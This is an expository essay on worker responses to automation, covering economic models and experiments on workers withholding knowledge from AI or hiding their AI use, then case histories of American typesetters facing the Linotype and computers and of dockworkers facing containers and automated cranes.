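In Cullen and colleagues' economic model, workers can protect their future wages by limiting what an AI learns from their work. For example, an experienced worker might produce $100 of output and, through bargaining, receive half of what the firm would lose without them. With no AI, the wage is $50. If records of this year's work train an AI that can produce $60 by itself, the firm would lose only $40 without the worker, so next year's wage falls to $20. If the worker holds back enough to limit the AI to $20 of output, next year's wage is $40.

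The employer can't require workers to share this knowledge by contract, because it doesn't know exactly what they know. But an employer that expects workers to withhold knowledge will pay them less now, since they produce less. If withholding is easy enough, everyone, including the employer, can end up worse off than if the AI did not exist. The employer would then gain by making a binding promise not to train AI on its workers' data.

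A worker who withholds knowledge from the AI achieves little if colleagues have already taught it most of what it needs. The same problem undermines the policy participants liked best, a right for each worker to sell their own data, which about 70% of those asked supported. If ten people do the same job in the same way, the firm needs data from only one of them and has no reason to buy it from the other nine. In the model, workers do better if they own the data jointly and bargain over it as a group, because the firm then gets either everyone's data or nobody's. Quiet resistance may therefore work best among organised workers, even though workers seem to resort to it when they can't organise.

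### Low use without fear of replacement

Workers can ignore an AI tool for a reason other than fear of losing their jobs, as Almog (2025) showed in *Barriers to AI Adoption*. In July 2025 Almog hired 450 US freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork to sort images into categories. For each image, they gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. The job paid $10, and the best 30% of workers would get an offer to repeat it for $20.

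A human resources specialist reviewed the workers' results. Some workers knew that the specialist would see only how accurate their final answers were, while others knew that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All of them knew that the specialist had to pick the people likely to be most accurate in the same task with the same AI, so they had no obvious reason to hide their use of it.

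Workers switched to the AI's answer 30.5% of the time when their use of it was private, but 26.2% of the time when the specialist could see it. In trying to look better at the job, they did it worse, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. Telling workers that the specialist had heard about their strong record on Upwork did not help.

Workers seemed to fear that relying on AI would make them look unsure of their own judgement. After the task, they chose which quality Upwork's public feedback should emphasise: effort, skill or confidence in their judgement. When the feedback would also show how much they had used the AI, the share choosing confidence more than doubled. Their fear was reasonable. Almog later asked returning workers to rate one another, and their pay depended on how accurate their chosen partner was. They marked people down slightly more for accepting three extra AI recommendations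 than for getting one answer wrong.

Almog measured what workers did, in a job where nothing suggested that the AI would replace anyone. A company that judges resistance by how often staff use a tool could therefore mistake embarrassment about being seen using it for opposition. If so, a promise never to lay anyone off could change nothing, and the company might do better to stop showing managers who uses the tool. The Pakistani soccer-ball workers who misled their factories' owners are a clearer case of resistance, because they disliked the technology itself.

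### Why famous disputes are a biased sample

Most accounts of how workers respond to machines include typesetters, dockworkers, Hollywood writers and nurses, who are well known partly because their unions were prepared to fight. A study limited to such cases includes only groups that resisted, so it cannot show why some groups resist and others don't.

During the Swing riots, about 74% of the parishes with a recorded threshing machine had no riot. A historian who read only about crowds smashing the machines would miss these parishes and might conclude that machines reliably led to riots. Studying only the parishes that rioted could also lead to the opposite mistake of thinking machines mattered little, because Caprettini and Voth's figures imply that roughly nine in ten of those parishes had no recorded machine, although the newspapers had missed many machines. Caprettini and Voth could estimate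 the effect of machines only because they included the 86% of parishes where nobody rioted.

Studying only famous cases is likely to exaggerate how often fear leads to action, because it leaves out the bookkeepers and bank clerks who were just as afraid and did nothing. It can also make leverage seem unimportant. If all the workers in a sample could shut down a port or a film studio, differences in leverage cannot explain much of the variation in their behaviour, even if leverage is the main reason they acted and the bookkeepers did not.

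To correct this, researchers need negative cases, in which some of the conditions for resistance were present but workers did not resist. The most useful ones would match a famous dispute in all but one respect. For a call centre that installs a voice bot, the comparisons might look like this:

| Condition to test | Workplaces to compare | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Workers expect to lose work | Two unionised call centres, only one of which gets the bot | More grievances and strike votes where the bot arrives |
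| They expect to lose more than they gain | Two unionised call centres that get the bot, only one of which guarantees jobs and pay | Less resistance where workers have the guarantee |
| They can act together | Two call centres that get the bot, only one of which has a union | Organised resistance in one, at most quiet resistance in the other |
| They have leverage | Two unionised call centres that get the bot, only one of which could keep answering calls during a strike | Stronger demands where a strike would cut off the calls |

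Researchers would also have to ask workers, before the bot arrives, what they expect. Afterwards, workers who have just been on strike may remember being more afraid than they were, and those who accepted the bot may remember being less afraid.

Counting only strikes would still give the wrong answer in some of these comparisons, because an employer that expects a strike may give way before one starts. The union with the most leverage could therefore have no strikes on record. The Commonwealth Bank dispute ended without a strike, so anyone counting only strikes would record it as a case of no organised action.

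## Typesetters and two waves of machines

American typesetters allow a fairer comparison than most famous disputes, because the same union faced two labour-saving machines about 75 years apart. Typesetters feared losing work to both machines, but the International Typographical Union (ITU) accepted the Linotype in the late 1880s with almost no resistance. In 1965 its New York branch, known as Big Six, won a veto over computer typesetting and kept it for nine years.

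### The Linotype

Until the late 1880s, compositors set type much as printers had in the sixteenth century, picking metal letters one at a time out of a case and lining them up. A Linotype operator typed at a keyboard instead. Each keystroke released a small brass mould for one letter. Once the moulds filled a line, the machine forced molten metal into them to cast the line as a single strip of type, then returned the moulds for reuse.

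The economist George Barnett, in *Chapters on Machinery and Labor* (1926), estimated how much hand work the Linotype could replace. Printers measured type in ems, squares as wide as the type is high. A hand compositor set about 1,000 ems an hour and a Linotype operator at least 4,000, so the roughly 7,500 Linotypes in the United States and Canada at the start of 1904 could do the work of 30,000 hand compositors. Many machines ran more than one shift, and the average was about 1.5 operators per machine, which raises the figure to 45,000. But operators worked eight hours a day and hand compositors had worked ten, which lowers it to 36,000.

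Barnett's estimate of potential displacement counts the hand compositors publishers would have needed to set the same amount of type. Far fewer people lost their jobs. In 15 New York printing offices that had installed 293 Linotypes by 1895, the number of printers fell from 1,512 to 968. This 36% drop amounted to fewer than two jobs per machine, compared with nearly five in Barnett's estimate.

Publishers mostly put their own compositors on the machines, and these beginners were slow. Cheaper typesetting also increased the amount of typesetting to be done. Newspapers stopped using ready-made columns known as plate matter, editors more freely discarded copy already in type, and competition made the papers thicker. After 1897 the extra work more than made up for the labour the machines saved. As in the earlier example of a tool that halves labour costs, the effect on jobs depended on how much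 more customers bought.

The years before that were hard, especially because the machine spread during the depression of the mid-1890s. Older compositors often could not work the keyboard fast enough. Some moved to small towns that had no machines yet, and others left printing.

In 1888, when fewer than 100 of the machines were running, the union's convention voted to recognise them. The next year the union ruled that only "practical printers" could operate them. This was a claim of jurisdiction, under which a union's contracts reserve certain work for its members.

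Local unions then made the rule easier for publishers to accept. They accepted lower pay while printers learned the machine, and several bought or rented Linotypes for members to practise on. The union kept apprentices off the machines almost entirely until 1903 to save the new jobs for displaced compositors. Some branches limited members to five days' work a week so unemployed printers could fill in. A few compositors tried to compete with the machine by working for less, but the union's president, William Prescott, warned that they would need to cut their pay by 40% to 60%.

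The printers who stayed did well. By 1904, between 80% and 90% of union machine operators worked at most 48 hours a week. In the ten largest cities they earned about 20% more an hour than hand compositors had in 1891, so they made roughly the same daily pay while working two hours less. Publishers readily agreed to shorter hours because they mainly needed more type in the last few hours before the presses ran. But the work was more tiring, and union rules against bonuses and output targets did little to slow the pace.

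### Claiming a machine and fighting it

When a union claims jurisdiction over a machine, the employer can install as many as it likes, and each one gives work to a member. The union therefore has some reason to help the machine succeed, whereas a union that opposes the machine is weakened by each installation. Jurisdiction determines who gets the jobs that remain and lets the union bargain over their pay and hours. It doesn't prevent displacement, since one Linotype operator still did the work of four compositors.

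Stonecutters tried to block the stone-planer, a power tool that smoothed building stone and cut simple mouldings, doing the work of seven or eight people with hammers and chisels. In June 1899 the Chicago union forced every planer in the city to stop, which idled more than $100,000 worth of machinery. The national union then tried to keep machine-cut stone out of towns that had no planers. Members near the quarries undermined the rule because they earned their living by finishing that stone. Contractors set up rival unions that accepted the planer without restrictions, and in 1908 the national union repealed its rules against it.

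By 1915 the planer and other new tools had probably displaced half the country's stonecutters. Opposition did delay the planer in some places. In St Louis, stonecutters backed by other building unions kept it out from 1900 until 1915.

Stonecutters would not have saved many more jobs by claiming the planer, since there was at most one planer operator for every ten stonecutters. Lower prices didn't save jobs either. The price of limestone in Chicago fell from $1.85 per cubic foot in the late 1880s to about $1.13 in 1913, but builders were turning to concrete and terracotta, so they didn't use more stone.

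Glass-bottle makers are a better test of policy, because one union faced two different machines. The Glass Bottle Blowers' Association accepted the semi-automatic machines that spread after 1898 and claimed the jobs operating them. Few members had to leave the trade, mostly because demand for bottles was growing quickly for other reasons. A rival union, the Flint Glass Workers, had demanded that labour costs be as high for a machine-made bottle as for a handmade one, and the machines went to non-union factories.

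The Owens machine, which came next, was fully automatic and cut the labour cost of 144 beer bottles from $1.47 to 10 cents. In 1906 its attendants earned 20 cents an hour, while a skilled blower earned about $7 a day, so the union did not press for the jobs. Instead, the union reduced the number of apprentices, tried to share out the remaining work and accepted pay cuts on handmade bottles. These measures hardly slowed the machine's spread. Between 1905 and 1924, the industry's skilled and semi-skilled jobs fell from 10,000 to fewer than 3,000, although output rose by half.

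| Machine | Hand workers matched by one operator | Use of the old skill | Union policy | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linotype | 4 | Nearly all of it | Claimed the jobs | Small after the early years |
| Semi-automatic bottle machine | 4 | Some of it | Bottle Blowers claimed the jobs | Small |
| Stone-planer | 8 | Some of it | Tried to block the machine | About half the trade, including the effect of other tools |
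| Owens bottle machine | 18 | None | Shared and cheapened the remaining hand work | Most of the trade |

Barnett concluded that displacement depended mainly on the machine and the market, and that unions could change it only "within very narrow limits". Unions were much better at protecting the wages of members who kept their jobs. Even the stonecutters' pay rose only slightly less than that of similar trades. Unions' efforts to claim the new jobs worked best when each operator replaced few hand workers, when the old skill made operators more productive and when sales grew. Barnett thought opposition might succeed if a machine saved little and the union controlled everyone who worked alongside it, but that no policy was right in every case.

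Union leaders at the time believed otherwise. Samuel Gompers, president of the American Federation of Labor, credited the printers' success to the strength of their union, and one of the federation's organisers thought that without the union, typists would have been running the Linotypes. Barnett replied that employers had tried unskilled operators in several cities and given up. Non-union offices also hired printers, though no union rule required them to.

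The second point is weaker than it looks, because the union had trained many operators, and a non-union office may have hired whoever already knew the machine. But printers also ran the Linotype in other countries, so their skill probably mattered more than the union's strength. Barnett studied only four kinds of machine, all in trades with strong unions, so the comparison provides little evidence about workers with a weak union or none.

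### The strike of 1962–63

By the 1960s computers could prepare punched paper tape that ran a typesetting machine without anyone at the keyboard. Another new method, photocomposition (or "cold type"), produced letters as photographic images and needed no molten metal.

Bertram Powers, the president of Big Six, expected tape to set sports results, stock prices and presidential speeches before long. "We want jurisdiction over those machines," he said in Time's *Labor* (1963). The ITU had made the same demand about the Linotype in 1889.

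On 8 December 1962, printers struck four New York newspapers, and the owners of the others closed theirs too, according to 6sqft's *How two 1960s strikes shaped NYC's newspaper culture forever*. The shutdown lasted 114 days. Only about 3,000 of the 20,000 people it put out of work belonged to Powers's union, which shows how much leverage a small craft could have.

Automation was just one of the issues. The Daily News reported that the printers had opened negotiations with 48 proposed changes to their contract. They wanted $19 a week on top of their $145, a shorter week and paid sick leave. Powers said the most important issue was the contract's expiry date, which the union wanted to move from early December to the end of October. This would give the printers more leverage in their next strike, which would fall just before elections and the Christmas advertising season, when publishers had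 most to lose.

Neither side would give way on "bogus", copy that printers set only to throw away. Advertisers often sent newspapers an advertisement that someone else had already set. Under the union's rules, the newspaper's own printers set it again and then melted down the type, as *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away* (2019) explains. Suppose an advertisement takes two hours to set and runs in seven newspapers. The papers could share that one setting, but if each has to set it again, they pay for another 14 hours of labour.

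Bogus work kept printers employed by cancelling the savings from a cheaper method. Time magazine called it "the worst sort of featherbedding" (pay for unnecessary work). It also gave the union something to trade, since publishers would presumably have paid a good deal to end it.

In March 1963 the printers rejected a settlement worth $12.63 that Powers had recommended, by 1,621 votes to 1,557, Time reported. The strike ended on 31 March. By its eleventh week it had cost about $33 million in wages and $55 million in newspaper revenue. History of Information's *The International Typographical Union Local No. 6 Goes on Strike* attributes the closure of four of the city's seven newspapers to the strike. That is hard to establish because at least two papers were already in financial trouble. Even so, a union that forces weak newspapers to close can eliminate more jobs than a computer would.

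### A veto and its price

In April 1965 the printers won a contractual veto over automation machinery. Theodore Kheel, a mediator in the city's newspaper disputes, called it "a confession of failure" by the publishers, according to Time. The Newspaper Guild, which represented journalists and office staff, then demanded the same veto from the New York Times. After striking for about three weeks, the Guild got only a promise that it would keep jurisdiction over jobs connected with new machines.

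The two unions faced the same employer in the same year, so the difference between their contracts probably reflects leverage. Time's *Unions* reported the ITU president's claim that the Guild could not close a single newspaper by striking alone. Printers could also find work in commercial print shops if a newspaper failed, so a long strike was less risky for them than for reporters.

By then the Times had given its printers an attrition guarantee, which ruled out layoffs, according to Time's *Newspapers*. The printers therefore had much less need of a veto to protect their jobs, but a veto also let them demand payment for allowing the machine.

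In 1965, the New York Post wanted to use a computer to speed up typesetting and cut costs, and Big Six demanded half of the wage savings. The publisher, Dorothy Schiff, refused to pay anything while the paper was in poor financial shape, and got rid of the computer.

Half of the wage savings can be more than the Post's whole gain from the computer. Suppose the computer saved $100,000 a year in wages and cost $60,000 a year to run. The Post would gain $40,000 but owe the printers $50,000, so it would be better off without the machine. The union may have wanted only a share of the gain, as in the earlier bargaining example. The Post could more easily have afforded a share of the savings left after paying for the computer.

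### The 1974 contract

The printers lost leverage as the machines improved. In September 1973 Powers went to a trade show disguised as an apprentice and asked a salesman whether a new photocomposing machine was worthwhile. The salesman replied that it was worthwhile enough to make union printers irrelevant, according to a Vanity Fair article quoted by History of Information. In May 1974 the printers struck the Daily News and found that it could print two million papers a day without them. NYU Special Collections' *New York Daily News Printers Locked Out* calls the stoppage a lockout, in which the employer keeps workers out, so the two sides may have disagreed about who started it.

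On 29 July 1974 Big Six agreed to let the publishers automate. In return, the publishers effectively guaranteed the jobs of 1,785 employees and full-time substitutes, 810 of them at the Times, according to History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*. Members approved the eleven-year contract by 1,009 votes to 41, Time's *The Press* reported.

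Publishers offered a surprising amount to a union that could no longer stop the Daily News. They may have doubted that they could keep printing for months without the printers, or that the Times could print without them at all. They also wanted the union to give up its contractual control over automation, so the printers could still demand something in return for their consent.

The guarantee protected the printers more than it protected their union. Big Six could no longer bring young printers into the newspapers' composing rooms, and by 2012 only one person covered by the guarantee was still on the Times payroll. In *Working-Class New York*, Freeman (2021) finds a similar pattern among five groups of New York workers, including garment workers and dockworkers. Their unions had some success protecting members' jobs but less success preserving blue-collar jobs for the next generation. Yale's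 clerical union fears the same gradual loss of posts, though the printers received a binding promise in exchange for theirs.

Such promises could stay valuable for decades. Printers at Detroit's newspapers also had lifetime guarantees. A contract signed some time after a strike there ended in 1997 offered about 90 of them $70,000 each to retire early, according to the Communications Workers of America (CWA).

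The Times first aimed to switch to computers in 1964, but it set its last Linotype issue on 2 July 1978, when it still had 160 of the machines. The union could have caused at most ten of those fourteen years of delay, because the last four came after it had agreed to the switch. It probably caused fewer, since new technology often arrives later than planned. But many other American newspapers adopted cold type in the 1960s, so the printers probably did delay it in New York.

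### What changed between the two machines

The biggest change was that computers needed less of the printers' skill than the Linotype had. A Linotype worked best with a trained compositor at the keyboard, so a publisher who bought one still needed printers. With a computer, a reporter who types a story has already done most of the typesetting. A union can claim jurisdiction over typing the story a second time, but that work is redundant, like the older practice of "bogus", in which printers reset material that had already been set.

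This also explains much of the change in displacement and leverage. If a machine needs printers to run it, some of them keep their jobs and a strike can stop the machine, but the union loses both advantages if the machine can run without them. Demand mattered too. Cheap typesetting made newspapers thicker in the 1890s, whereas New York's papers in the 1960s were closing and losing readers to television.

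Printers in the Wapping dispute in east London lost their control over newspaper production before they had negotiated anything in return for it. In January 1986 Rupert Murdoch's News International moved four national newspapers to a plant in Wapping that it had said was for a new London paper. About 5,500 print workers went on strike, and the company dismissed them. Members of the electricians' union ran the plant, and journalists typed their stories directly into its computers. The strike collapsed after about a year without winning the jobs back. New British laws had made it harder for other unions to help, so technology was not the only reason for the defeat.

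Employers presented both the Linotype and the computer as ways to cut costs, and many early Linotype buyers openly hoped to run it with unskilled workers. How employers framed the machines therefore can't explain why the ITU accepted the Linotype and held back the computer. The terms on which the machines were introduced and the printers' place in the new process differed much more than the framing did.

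| | Linotype, 1887–1904 | Computer typesetting in New York, 1962–78 |
|---|---|---|
| Employers' frame | Cheaper type, perhaps set by unskilled workers | Cheaper and faster type |
| Workers' belief | Cheaper workers might take over the machine | Tape and computers would do the work |
| Displacement | Heavy in the mid-1890s, small afterwards | Nearly the whole craft, mostly through attrition at the Times |
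| Leverage | Strong, and the machine needed printers | Strong in 1962, much weaker by 1974 |
| Terms | Printers ran the machine, usually for eight hours a day | A veto from 1965, then guaranteed jobs in return for automation |
| Pace | About ten years across the trade | Fourteen years at the Times from first plan to last Linotype issue |

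## Dockworkers, containers and automated cranes

American dockworkers could close every port on a coast, and their two unions used that power differently when the shipping container arrived. The International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), which covers the Pacific coast, agreed in 1960 to accept money in exchange for giving up rules that protected jobs. The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which covers the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, made employers pay for using containers and spent decades fighting over who could pack them. In 2024 the ILA went on strike again, partly over automated cranes.

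### How the container saved labour

Before containers, trucks brought loose cargo to the pier. Longshoremen unloaded it piece by piece, checked and sorted it, stacked it on pallets, drove the pallets to the ship by forklift and lifted them into the hold with a sling or hook, as the US Supreme Court described in a 1980 ruling on the ILA's contracts. A container is a metal box 20 to 40 feet long that can hold more than 30,000 pounds. Once packed at a factory or warehouse, it can travel by truck and ship to the customer without anyone opening it.

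On the Pacific coast, union rules limited many sling loads to 2,100 pounds, so lifting one full container could replace more than 14 sling loads. Containers also eliminated most of the sorting and stacking. Extra workers add little at a pier with nothing to unpack, so the container was a clear substitute for most longshoremen. It made a few of them more valuable, chiefly the crane operators. Some of the work moved instead of disappearing, because a warehouse worker miles inland could now pack the container.

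*Why Containerization Didn't Reduce Ocean Shipping Costs, At First* (Bridgman, 2021) reports that containers carried 14% of New York's general cargo (goods other than bulk cargoes such as oil and grain) in 1967 and 31% in 1970. The port's longshoremen handled 38% more tons an hour in 1970 than in 1966, and 136% more by 1975.

The Pacific coast changed even more. These figures come from employers' records that Keesling (1979) published in *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends*. The tonnage counts each ton of dry bulk cargo as a fifth of a ton, because bulk cargo needs less handling.

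| Year | Cargo (million tons) | Hours worked (millions) | Tons per hour (1960 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 19.9 | 23.8 | 100 |
| 1966 | 31.2 | 26.7 | 140 |
| 1969 | 39.7 | 24.3 | 195 |
| 1970 | 39.5 | 19.7 | 240 |
| 1973 | 46.1 | 15.7 | 350 |
| 1977 | 56.5 | 12.0 | 561 |

At the 1977 pace, longshoremen could have handled the cargo of 1960 in about 4.2 million hours, 82% fewer than it took at the time. Actual hours fell by only 49% because cargo nearly tripled. Keesling warns that tons per hour is a rough measure, since the mix of cargo also changed.

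At first, cheaper shipping contributed little to the growth in trade. Bridgman finds that between 1967 and 1973, freight costs on US imports fell by only 0.3 percentage points as a share of the goods' value. Tariffs fell by 5.6 points in the same period, with the largest cuts on manufactured goods, which fit well in containers. Dockworkers therefore kept some of their hours because trade negotiations had lowered tariffs, rather than because the containers replacing them had made shipping cheaper.

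### The Pacific coast agreement of 1960

The ILWU had built up rules that kept crews large. Employers customarily assigned eight longshoremen to the hold at each hatch, and four worked while the other four rested. Cargo that arrived on a pallet had to be set on the dock and moved to another pallet before it could go aboard. Like setting the printers' "bogus" type, this extra handling was work the job didn't require.

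In 1957 the union's leaders informally decided to let employers buy out these rules. Keesling gives two reasons. Trucks and railways were taking coastal cargo from ships, partly because longshore labour was so expensive, and the leaders feared that the government would impose worse terms if they refused to change. Three years of negotiations followed, including a test of whether the union would keep its word. In 1959 the employers agreed to put $1.5 million into a first fund.

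The two sides also had to decide what form the payment would take. Since the early 1950s the employers had offered a share of the gains from mechanisation. In May 1960 they instead offered a guaranteed wage in return for the freedom to run the work as they chose, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Industry, 1934-65* (1966). The union accepted the principle, but the two sides did not agree until October on exactly what the employers were buying and how much they would pay.

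The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) sets out what the employers got:

- They could change work methods, use "labor-saving devices" and stop hiring "unnecessary men".
- They no longer had to move cargo from one pallet to another.
- They could cut the crew in the hold from eight to four, adding two people to unload cargo by hand or four to load it by hand.
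- They could exceed the old limit on sling loads wherever the method of work had changed.
- If the union disputed the crew size for a new method, they could use their own number until the grievance procedure settled the matter.

The union kept the right to object to "speed-up", which the memorandum defined as an onerous workload on the individual worker. Greater output from better equipment didn't count as speed-up. Employers also promised that only longshoremen would do the cargo handling that remained on the dock.

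In return, the employers agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years, which brought the fund to $29 million. About $3 million a year was for early retirement, cash payments and death benefits, and $2 million was for an income guarantee. Fully registered longshoremen would receive at least 35 hours' pay a week if mechanisation reduced their work, but not if a slump in trade reduced it. The settlement also prohibited layoffs due to automation. A longshoreman who qualified for the full retirement payment could leave with $7,920.

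The agreement also made resistance expensive. If longshoremen stopped work in breach of it, for example by striking against a new machine, the employers could reduce the workers' compensation by up to $13,650 a day, roughly one day's share of the annual $5 million.

This was close to the compensation in the earlier bargaining example. At first the employers hardly needed to pay for lost work, because trade grew so quickly that hours rose until 1966. Average weekly hours never fell below 35, so the guarantee was never used, and its fund still held $13 million when the agreement ended. The parties divided the money among the eligible longshoremen, who each got $1,223.

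The employers did much better. Keesling cites an estimate that they gained a net $120 million, and *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, from the local history archive FoundSF, puts their savings at about $200 million. A quarter of the higher figure would have been $50 million, so the union might have earned more from the share of the gains that employers had once offered it. But a share would have paid little if the new methods had failed, and nobody in 1960 could know how well they would work.

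Most of the early productivity gain came from changing work rules rather than from containers. Paul Hartman, an economist whose study Keesling cites, estimated that productivity rose about 32% between 1960 and 1964, chiefly because restrictive rules had been removed. Bridgman notes that the 1960 agreement never mentions containers, which shippers still considered a specialised domestic technology. The Pacific Maritime Association (2019) nevertheless told the Port of Los Angeles that the agreement had included containerisation, and cited this history as evidence that employers and workers had traditionally seen technology as "benefitting all sides".

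The guarantee and the retirement money covered only fully registered longshoremen, or "A men". Partly registered "B men" and casual workers got neither, and they were the first to go without work when there wasn't enough. According to FoundSF's *B Men and Automation*, they also did more of the work in the hold, where the pace had risen most. Only A men were union members, so the people with the worst terms had no vote on them. This is an extreme case of Parker's argument that a union's policy depends on whose jobs are at risk, because many of those at risk were outside the union.

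Some longshoremen wanted more machines. According to the trade publication Air Freight News, the union complained that employers were raising productivity by increasing workloads without buying equipment, and in 1963 it demanded forklifts and other machinery. A longshoreman lifting sacks in a hold could welcome a forklift even if it meant that the next crew would be smaller.

### Why a strike followed in 1971

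The 1966 contract increased the fund to $6.9 million a year. It offered longshoremen aged 62 or over with at least 25 years' service up to $13,000 to retire, and reduced the payment for each month they delayed. But it dropped the income guarantee, which must have looked unnecessary after nearly six years without a claim. Even so, 42% of A men voted against the contract.

In 1960 longshoremen secured a guarantee against loss of work, but the loss they feared came about a decade later, just after the guarantee ended. Between 1969 and 1970, their hours fell by 19% while the amount of cargo barely changed.

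On 1 July 1971, about 15,000 longshoremen began the first coastwide strike in 23 years. It lasted 134 days, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969–July 1975* (1974), though some accounts say 130. President Nixon interrupted it in October with a court order under the Taft-Hartley Act, which can suspend a strike for 80 days. By then the workers had lost $45 million in wages and benefits, or about $3,000 each.

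The hardest issue was who would pack containers. The 1960 agreement protected longshoremen's work on the dock, but a container packed in a warehouse didn't need to be packed there. A 1969 supplement tried to bring some packing back to the docks, but members of the Teamsters, the truck drivers' and warehouse workers' union, were already doing it for freight companies. Longshoremen had given up their old work rules, and containers could now move their remaining work to places the contract didn't cover. The historian Levinson (2012) argues in *Strife on the Waterfront a Reaction to 1950s Technology* that nobody could have foreseen this in 1960.

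The union also wanted a full week's work or pay, and it objected to "steady men", skilled longshoremen who worked almost exclusively for one company. The Los Angeles and Long Beach ports had about 300 of them. Employers wanted to choose people who knew their equipment, while the union wanted its hiring hall to assign the work, as it did for other longshoremen. Containers had made steady men more valuable, and the two sides were in effect fighting over whether these workers would be loyal to the company or the hiring hall.

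The settlement of February 1972 restored guaranteed weekly pay, set at 36 hours for A men and 18 for B men, who had received nothing in 1960. Employers also agreed to a tax of $1 per ton on containers packed by other workers within 50 miles of a port. The federal Pay Board, which was controlling wages to limit inflation, then cut the first raise from 72 cents an hour to 42. In May a federal judge ruled that the container tax and the union's claim to local packing were illegal.

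FoundSF's *Why the 1971-72 ILWU Strike Failed* goes too far in calling the raise a sop to a union that had lost its demands for job security. The guarantee survived, and a new contract in 1973 promised that the registered workforce would shrink only by attrition unless both sides agreed otherwise. But the employers' liability for the guarantee was capped at $5.2 million a year, which at $5 an hour would support only about 560 A men with no work at all.

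The guarantees spread out the loss of jobs. The contracts covered about 18,000 people in 1958, 15,000 in 1971 and 13,000 in 1973, a fall of 28% over 15 years. Hours fell faster, by 34% between 1960 and 1973, so some of the displacement came as fewer hours per longshoreman.

### Royalties and packing rules on the Atlantic coast

The ILA's first agreement on containers, signed with New York employers in 1959, let them use any kind of container without restriction. In return, they agreed to pay royalties on containers that people outside the union loaded or unloaded away from the pier. Royalties don't give anyone work, but they give workers a continuing share of the gains. They also rise with the number of containers that arrive, unlike the ILWU's fixed payments.

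The union also won a guaranteed annual income. According to Levinson's *What's at Stake in the Longshore Negotiations*, the ILA agreed in 1965 to accept containers in exchange. From 1966, according to Bridgman, the guarantee paid enrolled longshoremen for at least 1,400 hours a year, even if there was no work for them. Most of those who lost work were in Manhattan and Brooklyn, since the new container terminals were across the harbour in New Jersey.

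These terms absorbed much of the saving. Between 1966 and 1975, wage costs per ton in New York fell by 45% after inflation, but total labour costs per ton fell by only 14%, because spending on benefits rose. Bridgman estimates that total costs would have fallen by 58% in a perfectly competitive port. The union represented longshoremen along the whole coast, so shippers could not avoid it by sending a ship to the next port.

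But the union's terms cost more in some ports than in others. New York paid for its guarantee with a tax on each container, which encouraged shippers to use Savannah, Houston and other southern ports instead. Levinson adds that some local union officers in the South made their own deals with employers. The guarantee protected older members in Brooklyn, but it may have helped move future jobs to Georgia and Texas. New York employers were still paying displaced longshoremen out of a container tax in 2005.

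The ILA wanted work for its members as well as money, and in 1967 it demanded that they pack and unpack every container that crossed the piers. After a long strike, it settled in 1969 for the Rules on Containers. The rules mainly covered containers that would otherwise be packed or unpacked within 50 miles of the port by someone other than the cargo owner's staff. Longshoremen had to do that work at the pier, and a shipping company that broke the rule owed $1,000 per container. About 80% of containers still crossed the piers unopened.

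Longshoremen packed and unpacked the other 20%, even if somebody else had to do the same work again. For example, a trucking company might have to unload a container near the port and put the goods on its own trucks to meet state weight limits, after longshoremen had already unpacked the same goods at the pier.

Trucking and freight companies complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labour law. The board ruled that the union was unlawfully trying to take other people's work, because longshoremen had never packed containers away from the pier. In 1980 the Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the board should have started from the longshoremen's traditional job of loading and unloading cargo and asked whether the rules preserved it.

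In 1985 the US Supreme Court upheld the rules, including those that preserved work the container had made unnecessary. It reasoned that agreements to preserve work exist because new technology eliminates it. The court didn't endorse the rules as efficient, saying that efficiency wasn't the legal question. ILWU members had lost similar protections in lower courts 13 years earlier, so the two unions' different results partly reflect which judges heard their cases and when.

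### The strike of October 2024

The royalties were still being paid after most of the people they were meant to compensate had died. In the ILA's 2012 negotiations, they were the main obstacle to a new contract covering nearly 15,000 longshoremen, according to Capital & Main's *New Longshore Contract*. By 2024 the union's main concern was a crane on rails that stacks containers in the yard. In a semi-automated version, the crane makes part of each movement by itself and a worker watching by video lifts and places the container, so one person can look after several cranes.

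The ILA went on strike for three days in October 2024, its first coastwide strike since 1977. It suspended the strike after employers agreed to a 62% pay rise over six years, but the two sides left automation for later talks. Baertlein (2025) reports in *US Port Labor Talks to Resume on Tuesday* that the union then sought to remove concessions it had made on semi-automated cranes in earlier contracts. Employers replied that ports needed the cranes to stay competitive.

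The strikers had a lot of leverage. Wiseman (2025), in *U.S. longshoremen have reached a tentative agreement with ports and shippers*, puts their number at 45,000, though Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* gives 20,000. Economists expected a strike to start damaging the economy if it lasted much more than a week. Nixon had used a law to send the ILWU back to work in 1971, but President Biden promised not to use it against the ILA, and President-elect Trump publicly took the union's side. The union's leverage was probably limited mainly by the fact that too expensive a contract would divert cargo to the Pacific.

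The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) and the employers' group, USMX, reached a tentative agreement on 8 January 2025. In a joint statement published by USMX (2025), they said the agreement would protect current jobs and allow technology that would "create more jobs while modernizing" the ports. The next day the ILA (2025) told its members that it had won "iron-clad protections against automation and semi-automation".

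The terms are narrower than either statement. Labor Notes, a publication for union activists, described them before the full contract was public:

- Employers cannot introduce equipment that is "devoid of human interaction".
- Both sides must agree on any new technology, and an arbitrator decides if they can't.
- Employers must add one job for each semi-automated crane, including those already in use.
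- Employers pay royalties on all containerised cargo again. They had previously kept half of the royalties above a certain tonnage.

The protection against full automation seems solid, but the protection against semi-automation is mainly a requirement that ports add jobs when they add cranes. The Port of Virginia had 116 semi-automated cranes and planned to add 36 over the next several years. The union therefore failed to undo its earlier concessions and was instead compensated for extending them.

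Labor Notes adds that a semi-automated terminal will still need fewer people than a conventional one. Suppose a terminal has ten cranes and works two shifts a day. With one operator per crane, it needs 20 operators. If one person can run five semi-automated cranes, it needs only four operators, and the contract adds ten jobs, one per crane, for a total of 14 workers. If the contract instead required an extra worker for each crane on every shift, the total would be 24, and semi-automation would increase employment. Labor Notes' account implies the lower figure.

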